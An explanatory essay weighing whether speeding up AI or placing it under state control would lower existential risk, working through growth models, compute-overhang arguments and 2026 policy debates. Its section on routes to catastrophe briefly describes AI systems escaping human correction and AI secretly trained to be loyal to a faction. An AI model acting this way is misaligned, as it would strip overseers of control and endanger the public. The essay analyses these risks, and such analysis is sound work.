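# Could speeding up AI and putting it under state control lower existential risk?

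## What exactly is being claimed?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. The idea was once discussed mainly by a small group of philosophers and computer scientists. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a public statement ranking the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, and by 2026 the American president and the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing in public about how fast to develop AI.

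Most people who worry that AI poses an existential risk want it to arrive more slowly and want power over it to be spread widely. Of the smaller group who disagree, some think the world would be safer if powerful AI came sooner, others think it would be safer if a government controlled it, usually the American one, and a few think both. These positions are easy to confuse because an argument for one often sounds like an argument for another.

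### Existential risk, AGI and superintelligence

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. Bostrom illustrates the importance of permanence with a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, which would be extremely horrible but "endurable" in the technical sense, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would count as existential if it had no prospect of ever ending.

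An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Existential risk is the probability that such a catastrophe ever happens, from any cause, so if a policy makes AI safer but nuclear war more likely, both effects count.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several definitions, which differ over whether to judge a catastrophe by how things finally turn out or by what one could expect at the time. The choice makes little difference for extinction, but it matters quite a lot for dictatorship. Suppose a junta seizes control of the most powerful AI, with a 95% chance that nobody ever dislodges it. If we judge by expectations, the catastrophe happens on the day of the coup, but if we judge by outcomes, nobody can be sure for centuries whether it has happened.

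Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could help build its own successor.

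Writers disagree about what counts as AGI, and even more about when it will arrive. In the 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years off, while Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A policy that brings AGI forward by two years would be a modest change on Kreps's forecast, but would remove nearly all the remaining time on Brundage's.

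### Four claims

- The speed claim: building advanced AI sooner lowers existential risk.
- The control claim: putting AI development under state control lowers existential risk.
- The joint claim: doing both lowers it.
- The trade-off claim: one or both of these policies are good on balance, even if they raise existential risk.

The claim about speed needs to specify which developers would speed up. If every developer gains a year, superintelligence arrives a year earlier and nobody's lead changes. If only American developers gain a year, their lead over China grows too. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that speeding up the leading country could reduce racing, because a country that is further ahead is freer to go slowly later. This argument supports lengthening the lead, but not speeding up every developer.

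The joint claim doesn't follow from the speed claim and the control claim. State control might lower the risk because a government could slow down, in which case speeding up would cancel the benefit. The two policies also affect each other. Forethought's researchers expect that merging all Western projects would speed up development by pooling computing power, but slow it down by adding bureaucracy and reducing innovation. They don't know which effect would be larger. The joint policy has official backing. As Rendall and colleagues note, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 that the government set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to race to AGI.

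The trade-off claim is the odd one out, because a person can accept it and still think that speed makes existential catastrophe more likely. Its clearest statement is by Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Suppose also that superintelligence, if it goes well, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy whenever

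(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That number depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk would drop to a third. This simple model also includes only two options, launching now or never. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research continues, the best delay is typically a few years, and for many parameter settings the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

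More importantly, the calculation counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the loss of future generations. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to a discussion forum, he explained that he had originally planned to cover how to minimise existential risk but had cut it for length. His earlier work suggests that the answer to that question could be very different, because if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. So the 97% is not evidence that speeding up AI would lower existential risk, though someone could easily cite it that way.

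Conversely, a policy could lower existential risk slightly and still be a bad one if it led to a decade under a brutal but removable regime.

### Compared with what?

All four claims compare a policy with what would happen without it. A policy can be "net-positive" only relative to such a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the answer. To use invented numbers, suppose a single American government project would carry a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. It would lower the risk by five percentage points if the alternative were an unregulated race with a 15% chance, but raise it by three if the alternative were a regulated industry with a 7% chance.

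Hadshar and Davidson, researchers at Forethought, question the control claim. They argue that merging rival companies would remove the pressure to race each other, but that the gain might be small because the alternative could be several well-regulated companies. Those companies would also have some reason to inspect one another's systems and publish safety research.

Bostrom makes a similar point against people who want to stop, arguing that there is no "risk-free baseline". Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people will keep dying every day, and humanity will stay exposed to other dangers, which may grow as other technologies improve. This is right, but it shows only that the risk of waiting is above zero, not how large it is.

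The baselines that come up most often are a regulated industry, an unregulated race, an international treaty and a pause. Advocates and critics usually describe the last two in too little detail. A pause ends at some point, and the risk depends on what developers do next and on who kept working in the meantime. Countries may refuse to sign a treaty, or may sign it and cheat. Anyone asking whether a policy lowers the risk should compare it with what would probably happen otherwise, but whether a government should adopt it depends on how it compares with the best option that government could actually carry out.

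In the United States, the default in late 2026 is somewhere between a regulated industry and an unregulated race. Private companies build AI, and an executive order of June 2, 2026 asks them to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that several companies also signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits at the end of September.

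### Five routes to catastrophe

A policy can make one kind of disaster less likely and another more likely, so an overall verdict has to consider each kind separately.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Even without malice, an AI system pursuing a badly specified goal could harm people as a side effect, for example by using up resources they need. Speeding up AI leaves less time to learn how to prevent loss of control, unless it gives the most careful developer a lead it can use to work on the problem. State control could end the race between Western companies, or it could prompt China to race harder.

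Misuse by small groups covers terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI to do things that once only states could do, such as making a biological weapon. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers this threat more serious than AI upsetting the nuclear balance between great powers. Faster progress would make dangerous tools available sooner, but it might do the same for vaccines and other defences. A single state project would leave thieves fewer targets but make the remaining one far more worth attacking.

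War between great powers could start because one side fears, rightly or wrongly, that a rival's AI will soon make its weapons useless. Speeding up AI might provoke an attack on a rival that seems about to pull ahead, or, as Kreps argues, it might shorten the uncertain period in which governments misjudge each other. State control could let governments signal their intentions more clearly than many separate companies can, but a national project could also look like preparation for war. Hadshar and Davidson mention a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as one possible response.

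Permanent tyranny means a dictatorship, national or worldwide, that nobody can ever remove. AI could make one possible by replacing the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal to obey has brought down dictators. Speeding up AI might let a democracy develop such AI before a dictatorship does, while leaving less time to build safeguards against a coup at home. State control could stop a company from seizing power, but it would also remove the rival developers best placed to notice that someone had trained an AI system to be secretly loyal to a faction.

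Dangers unrelated to AI are those that would threaten humanity even if AI stopped advancing, such as natural pandemics, asteroid impacts, and nuclear wars not caused by AI progress. Safe superintelligence could reduce many of these dangers, so developing it sooner would shorten humanity's exposure to them, unless the same progress also produced dangerous new technologies. A government could use AI to protect the public, or could keep it from outside scientists who would have used it for that purpose.

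### How much control?

"State control" covers arrangements that have very little in common.

Under regulation, the government sets rules and private owners decide the rest. The June executive order is weak even as regulation. According to Buntz, Donald Trump was going to sign an earlier version in May, with a 90-day review window, but cancelled the signing hours beforehand after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected that it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

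As a defence customer, the government can decide which military systems get built and on what terms, and a large enough customer can put strong pressure on its suppliers. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* describes how a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense in early 2026 led people in the industry to talk about outright nationalisation.

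Equity stakes vary most of all. According to CoinGape, the government bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without getting a board seat, and Trump has suggested the deal as a model for AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated giving the government 5% of each leading AI company, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares, partly so that the public has a say in how the technology develops. A 5% gift would mostly provide the government with income, while a 50% holding could give it control, although the columnist Dolan points out in *Automatic for the people?* that nobody has settled how the government would use its influence as a shareholder.

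Even a small government stake in an AI company could speed up AI development, although it looks like a form of control. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion. That stake would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

In an enforced merger, the government makes rival developers combine, while in nationalisation it takes ownership of them. Either can happen without the other, though people often treat them as one step. A government could own three laboratories that go on competing, or could force three private laboratories to merge into one that stays private. The proposal at the centre of the existential-risk debate goes furthest in both merging developers and putting them under state control. It calls for a centralised project, which is a single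 effort, run or directed by one government, that replaces competing developers at the frontier. Evidence about the government holding a 5% stake is therefore almost irrelevant to this proposal.

### Who is on which side

Bostrom favours moving quickly to benefit people now alive. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Kreps wants a fast and fairly open approach to AGI to promote stability between states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build a commanding lead and use part of it to improve safety. Trump rejects any slowdown, citing China, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have backed deliberate pacing.

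People divide differently over ownership. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), wants to take a dangerous technology away from a few very rich owners. Adam Thierer opposes both government ownership and government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Altman has said that building AGI might be better as a government project, though it doesn't seem likely to become one.

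Among those who want more caution, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to work with China on safety. Other writers would hand the most advanced research to an international agency. Hadshar and Davidson lean tentatively against a single Western project because of the power it would concentrate. Their firmest advice is that readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good.

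## Can faster technological progress lower the total risk?

The best-developed case for speed comes from economics and concerns technology in general rather than AI. Aschenbrenner (2019) set out a first version in *Existential Risk and Growth* while at Columbia University, five years before he proposed that the United States build a commanding lead in AI. A working paper followed in 2020. The economist Philip Trammell, who had supervised the original project, later joined as co-author, and the two rebuilt the model. The fullest account is Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, which they revised again in December 2025.

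They argue that we usually don't have to choose between growth and survival, because faster progress typically makes an existential catastrophe less likely ever to happen, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

### Less time at each dangerous level

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of existential catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time:

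X = ∫ δ dt.

The probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk. X can be larger than 1 because it isn't itself a probability. If X is 0.1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%. If X is 1, the chance is 37%, and if X is infinite, it is zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin by supposing that the hazard rate depends only on the world's level of technology, A. At any given level the world has certain weapons, certain ways to engineer viruses and certain vaccines, and together these make it dangerous to some degree for as long as it stays there. This is state risk. If technology improves at rate Ȧ, the world takes dA/Ȧ years to cross a small step dA, so adding up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years gives

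X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Speed appears only in the denominator. Suppose the world has to pass through a range of technology levels where the hazard rate is 1% a year. If this takes 50 years, it adds 0.5 to X, and the chance of getting through is 61%. At twice the speed, it takes 25 years and adds 0.25, and the chance rises to 78%.

If the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, X is finite and any acceleration lowers it. If the hazard rate never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain, and acceleration can't make it more likely. Stopping is the worst option in this model, because even a tiny hazard rate makes catastrophe certain if it lasts for ever. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The 2024 paper describes a hypothetical shock that sets the world back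 to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were replayed enough times, one replay would presumably end in disaster.

An acceleration in this sense brings forward everything that comes later, while a boom followed by a bust brings forward only some of it. If a dangerous technology arrives two years early but the safer technologies after it arrive on the old schedule, the world spends two extra years in danger and the total risk goes up. So even in the model most favourable to speed, building a dangerous AI system sooner helps only if its safer successors also come sooner.

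### Would richer societies buy more safety?

None of this explains why the hazard rate would ever fall. Technology has arguably raised it so far, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that without some further reason to expect a fall, anyone speeding up progress to reduce risk would be acting on "blind hope".

The proposed reason is that safety is a luxury. As Aschenbrenner explained in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), people value life more as they grow richer, so faster growth leads society to move resources into safety sooner. Existential risk might then follow the same path as pollution that rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air, a pattern economists call the "environmental Kuznets curve".

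In the 2024 version a planner chooses the share *x* of potential consumption that people actually get to consume. The planner gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology makes the world more dangerous at any given *x*, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner aren't assuming that progress is safe. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future is worth less, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rate rises. Once people are rich, a bit more consumption matters little compared with staying alive to enjoy the future, and the planner starts paying for safety.

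How far the hazard rate then falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In that case the hazard rate eventually shrinks in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. With γ = 1.5, a common estimate in macroeconomics, the hazard rate halves each time consumption quadruples.

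Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with technology growing at 2% a year and a present hazard rate of 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the hazard rate rises for about another 25 years and then falls. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for a ten-year leap under an ideal planner, and most of the improvement in safety is far in the future. With these settings, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve. The gain would disappear if the same leap raised the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point through some channel outside the model.

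When Aschenbrenner, posting as leopold (2019), shared the first draft on a discussion forum in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter called riceissa pointed out that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. Another commenter, Alex HT, replied that faster growth would squeeze the risk curve into a shorter period, but conceded that the long-term benefits might never materialise if AI arrived within 50 to 100 years.

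The wealth effect also doesn't necessarily favour acceleration. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that richer societies "pivot to safety", giving up some growth for better odds of survival, but treats this as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things equal.

### When the discovery itself is dangerous

State risk is like rain falling on someone crossing a field, who gets less wet by running. In the same forum discussion, riceissa suggested a variation in which the raindrops hang motionless in the air, so a runner hits as many as a walker does.

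Transition risk is like the motionless drops. The danger comes from taking a step, such as switching on a new kind of AI, and not from living with the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent it by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress:

δ = Ȧ^ζ f(A),

where f(A) is how dangerous the discoveries are at each level of technology. Adding up over levels as before gives

X = ∫ Ȧ^(ζ−1) f(A) dA.

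If ζ = 1, acceleration doesn't change the total risk and only brings the same dangers closer together in time. If ζ is above 1, making several risky discoveries at once is more dangerous than making them one at a time, so acceleration raises the risk, other things equal. That would be the case if, for instance, developers needed time to learn from one AI system before building the next. If ζ is below 1, acceleration lowers the risk.

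Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the model of AI risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) implicitly sets ζ = 1. The total risk then depends on how far technology advances, not on how fast it gets there. Under that assumption, a slowdown has no safety benefit, but the best policy can still be to stop permanently at some level.

Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Suppose that at normal speed, some stretch of AI development adds 0.1 of state risk and *b* of transition risk, with ζ = 2. Now multiply the speed by *m*. The stretch takes 1/*m* as long, so the state risk becomes 0.1/*m*. The transition risk is multiplied by m^(ζ−1), which is just *m*, so

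X = 0.1/m + b·m.

This is smallest when *m* = √(0.1/*b*). If *b* is 0.1, normal speed is the safest. If *b* is 0.3, the safest speed is about 0.58 of normal. The chances of getting through the stretch without a catastrophe are:

| Speed | b = 0.02 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 81% | 78% | 70% |
| Normal speed | 89% | 82% | 67% |
| Double speed | 91% | 78% | 52% |
| Safest speed (multiple of normal) | 2.24 | 1 | 0.58 |

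With *b* = 0.3, doubling the speed raises the risk by about 15 percentage points, while slowing to the safest speed lowers it by about 4. With *b* = 0.02, doubling the speed lowers the risk by about 3 points, and halving the speed raises it by 8. Nobody knows *b* or ζ for AI, so we can't tell which column applies. Under the formula, people who disagree about speed would have to disagree about at least one of these two values.

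The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) words its conclusion similarly, saying that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is more careful than saying that acceleration usually lowers risk, because a growth rate can be positive and still be well below the present one. With *b* = 0.3, for example, the safest speed is positive but 42% slower than normal. Some readers have missed this difference. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, quotes the paper's statement that the safest growth rate can be finite, but then advises readers to express caution by steering and never by braking.

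Good policy could make speed safer than the table suggests. In the 2024 model, a planner who sees discoveries coming faster spends more on safety, and a brief acceleration then lowers the risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values (β = 2 and γ = 1.5) that limit is 5, which is very permissive. But it applies only after the planner has started giving up consumption for safety, which in the simulation is still about 25 years away. Until then the limit is 1. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that having no safety spending at all before the turning point is an awkward feature of their simplest version.)

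The permissive limit also depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works equally well however many laboratories are running, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates the savings from sharing safety measures, and that in other plausible models policy probably wouldn't make acceleration safe.

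### When safety keeps to the calendar

The 2024 paper contains its own example of acceleration doing harm. Suppose that safety improves simply as time passes, whatever happens to technology, so that δ = A·x with x = 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is

X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k), for k below 1.

If technology stands still (*k* = 0), X is 1 and humanity has a 37% chance of survival. At *k* = 0.5, X is 2 and the chance is 14%. At *k* = 1 or more, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Stagnation is the safest path in this model, whereas it was fatal in the first. The two models differ only in whether safety depends on the level of technology or on the date.

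Anyone proposing to speed up a technology needs to say which safeguards would speed up with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that faster progress can lower risk is for a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate arrives earlier by the same amount. They note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens might well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research together.

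Speeding up AI is far from sector-neutral, because it moves one dangerous technology ahead of the laws, treaties and safety research that might contain it. AI that does science could eventually narrow this gap by speeding up vaccine development and safety research too, but it would probably do less to speed up elections, court cases and negotiations between governments. The general result, even if correct, therefore only weakly supports the claim that speeding up AI could lower existential risk.

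Commentators have still used Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to argue for AI acceleration. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, whose full title calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk", presents the paper as a version of the view that growth makes societies able to handle new dangers. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, since in their model growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

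In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe over that period from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, when development runs at full speed, half of the hazard at every moment is state risk from operating the current model, and half is transition risk with ζ = 1.

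If safety knowledge never improved, slowing down in this scenario could only increase the risk. A 12-month pause at the start would add only about 0.02 to X, because the early models are weak, while one extra month at the very end would add about 0.6. Gan then assumes that developers learn about safety as time passes, and sets the rate of learning so that the early pause cuts the 75% to 40%, the forecasters' own guess. The 40% is therefore an input to the model and not evidence that pausing works. The difference between pausing early and pausing late is more useful, since it would hold in any scenario where the danger rises steeply with capability.

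### Poverty or rivalry?

According to the Kuznets argument, humanity spends too little on safety because it is not yet rich enough. Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, disagrees about the cause. In a criticism that another commenter copied into leopold's forum thread in 2020, he wrote that treating safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world "is assuming away approximately all of the problem".

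Nuclear weapons are Shulman's clearest example. If humanity decided together how much to spend on them, it would spend nothing. They exist because each state fears what the others could do to it, and growing richer doesn't remove that fear. Each country also has too little reason to pay for preventing a global catastrophe, because even the largest would suffer only part of the damage, and politicians think mostly about their terms in office. Shulman argues that if these problems were solved, the world could already have very low risk along with high consumption. While they remain unsolved, fear of losing out to a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology at any level of wealth.

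Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't answer Shulman directly in their 2024 paper, but they concede much of his argument. They list their assumption of optimal policy as a caveat, and cite later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that real policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. They maintain that slowing technology would lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of greater wealth. Countries have kept nuclear arsenals through eight decades of economic growth, which looks like a failure of that kind.

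The wealth effect retains some value despite Shulman's objection. In the draft model in Currie's *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), competitors stop racing once they're rich enough, although the outcome is often still inefficient. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique, written with Trammell's input, of the 2020 draft, suggests treating the assumption of optimal policy as a "best case" for coordination. It concludes that the draft should shift readers' views only a little on most points, because equally reasonable assumptions can easily overturn the results. The result it considers robust is that richer people would want to spend more on survival if they could act together.

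The philosopher David Thorstad has a different worry, about the "time of perils", the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. The model depends on a similar assumption, because X is finite only if the danger eventually fades. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the idea but still finds it weak. Aschenbrenner's early model tied existential risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, and consuming less would not by itself make a society's AI safe.

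Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this criticism doesn't apply to their later model, because its hazard rate rises with technology. They are right about the original version of the criticism, but the model relies on another strong assumption. Because β is greater than α, every advance in technology makes it possible to lower the hazard rate without reducing anyone's consumption. That seems reasonable for pandemics, where money buys detection and vaccines, but much less obvious for superintelligence, where the difficulty may be that nobody knows what spending would reduce the risk.

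If safety never catches up, the outcome looks more like a scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). In one version, the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. In another, the hazard rises towards a fixed ceiling. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that spending on safety could make the hazard fall again, unless something like a lack of coordination prevented this.

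Cumulative risk is infinite in both versions, so faster growth can't change the probability that extinction eventually happens, but it can bring extinction closer. If the hazard starts near zero and rises linearly, doubling the growth rate shortens the median time to extinction by about 29%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety, and that current efforts fall well short.

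How much that earlier date matters depends on what one is trying to protect. In the forum thread, Benjamin Todd asked Aschenbrenner whether the expected number of future lives might be a better goal than the chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner answered that worlds where humanity lasts a very long time are so much more valuable that they should dominate the decision. This amounts to acting as if growth leads to safety, on the grounds that humanity is doomed otherwise. *Deep dive 2* accepts this reasoning only if growth always pushes risk in the same direction. If growth raises risk for thirty years and lowers it afterwards, slowing down for those thirty years could save a world that wasn't doomed. Even a doomed civilisation might have a million good years left, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten its life.

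### Would superintelligence remove the other dangers?

The argument that safe superintelligence would shorten humanity's exposure to other dangers doesn't rely on wealth. Bostrom made a similar argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which also introduced the distinction between state risk and transition risk (there called step risk). Superintelligence can help humanity deal with other dangerous technologies if it comes before them, but if it comes last, humanity has to survive all of them without its help and still face the risk from superintelligence.

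The strength of this argument depends on how large the other dangers are. Natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, hardly matter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard rate is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, even a century's delay would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the risk.

Human-made dangers are larger, but estimates of them vary a lot. In the forum thread, riceissa started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19% chance of existential catastrophe from human causes over the next hundred years. After removing AI and unforeseen risks and reducing the figure for engineered pandemics, riceissa arrived at 0.3% to 4% for a century in which growth had stopped. Trammell replied that Ord's figure mostly reflects technologies that don't exist yet, and suggested that today's hazard rate might be about 1% a century, mostly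 from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, and that halting growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

A delay to superintelligence makes humanity safer if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add in the meantime. If those dangers pose a 4% risk per century, a ten-year delay adds about 0.4 percentage points. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI are between 5% and 10%. If the true figure is 10%, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by more than 4%, to below 9.6%, which is a small reduction to expect from ten years.

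The calculation changes if AI slows down and other technologies don't. riceissa's range is for a world where growth has completely stopped, but most proposals to slow AI would let biotechnology keep advancing. If engineered pathogens raised the risk from other causes to 0.5% a year, a ten-year delay would add about five percentage points of risk. The delay would then have to halve a 10% risk from AI to keep the total risk from rising.

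## Does building AI sooner leave more or less time to make it safe?

A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add, but this comparison assumes that AI progress would then resume at its old pace. Some people expect it to resume much faster, because chips would keep improving and researchers would keep having ideas during the delay. Once development restarted, AI might go from modest to extremely powerful within months. People who worry about this build-up of unused improvements, called an overhang, argue that building AI sooner leaves less time before the first dangerous systems appear, but more time to deal with them once they do.

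### Trading early days for late ones

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* favored a gradual transition because it would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. According to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many people at the company considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination. They thought shorter timelines would make coordination easier and leave less of an overhang in compute, the computing power available for AI. Takeoff is the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors.

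Gan's 18-month scenario illustrates how large the effect could be. In it, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of developers' research compute. If developers stopped for a year while chips kept accumulating, they would restart with four times the compute and progress twice as fast as before. After a three-year halt, they would have 64 times the compute and progress eight times as fast.

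The forum essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists other ways the supply of compute could jump, such as a breakthrough in computing technology or a rush of capital. It also relies on the claim that a day during takeoff is worth more for safety than a day before takeoff.

The two claims work together. Suppose that speeding up AI by one day now slows it by *c* days later, because developers have already used up some of the easy gains. If a late day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the trade pays when

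c × v > 1.

With *c* at one half, a late day has to be more than twice as valuable as an early one for the trade to be worthwhile. That seems quite plausible, because researchers near the end could study the dangerous systems directly and governments would be more attentive. But if *c* is zero, no value of *v* makes the trade worthwhile. If speeding up now also makes later progress faster, *c* is negative, and a higher *v* makes the loss worse.

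So the sign of *c* matters more than the value of late days, and that sign depends on what developers speed up. Software that gets more out of existing chips uses up slack, while new chip factories add it. In 2023, some safety researchers argued that better software for turning language models into agents, which carry out tasks step by step, was relatively harmless because it used up slack. If the field stayed neglected, they argued, it would improve in a rush once investors noticed it.

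### Chips and money respond to AI progress

OpenAI was not obviously acting on the argument. A commenter in the 2023 discussion asked why Altman was raising money to manufacture AI chips if he was worried about a compute overhang. The argument could be right even if OpenAI adopted it for convenience, but making more chips is clearly the wrong way to address an excess of them.

Commercial success has a similar effect. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, which helps to build better models, which bring in more revenue. Releasing a successful product a year early can therefore start this cycle a year early, and bring forward the chips as well as the AI. Another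 commenter in 2023 thought that ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race between companies and made coordination worse, the opposite of what OpenAI hoped short timelines would do.

It's also unclear whether building AGI early would mean a small compute overhang. A third commenter argued that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet have bought nearly as much compute as they could, so the overhang would be large. Someone else replied that if everyone stopped for ten years, AGI might afterwards run on a small cluster or even a laptop. They can both be right, because waiting makes each unit of compute cheaper, while rushing leaves more room to increase spending. Which effect matters more depends on how much of the available money developers are already spending.

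### Where recent progress has come from

The 2023 argument focused on hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

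Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows how much a new method can add. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and lower is better. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. GPT-4.5 scored only 137, despite a much better loss of 0.876. o1 and o3 differ from GPT-4o mainly in their reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. This stage also uses compute, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of new ideas from that of more chips. Still, it suggests that models of the GPT-4o generation had a lot of potential that nobody had found a way to use.

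Starting early evidently doesn't guarantee steady progress, since an overhang had already built up while the whole industry was going as fast as it could. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem before answering. A later jump came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, "not AI assistance".

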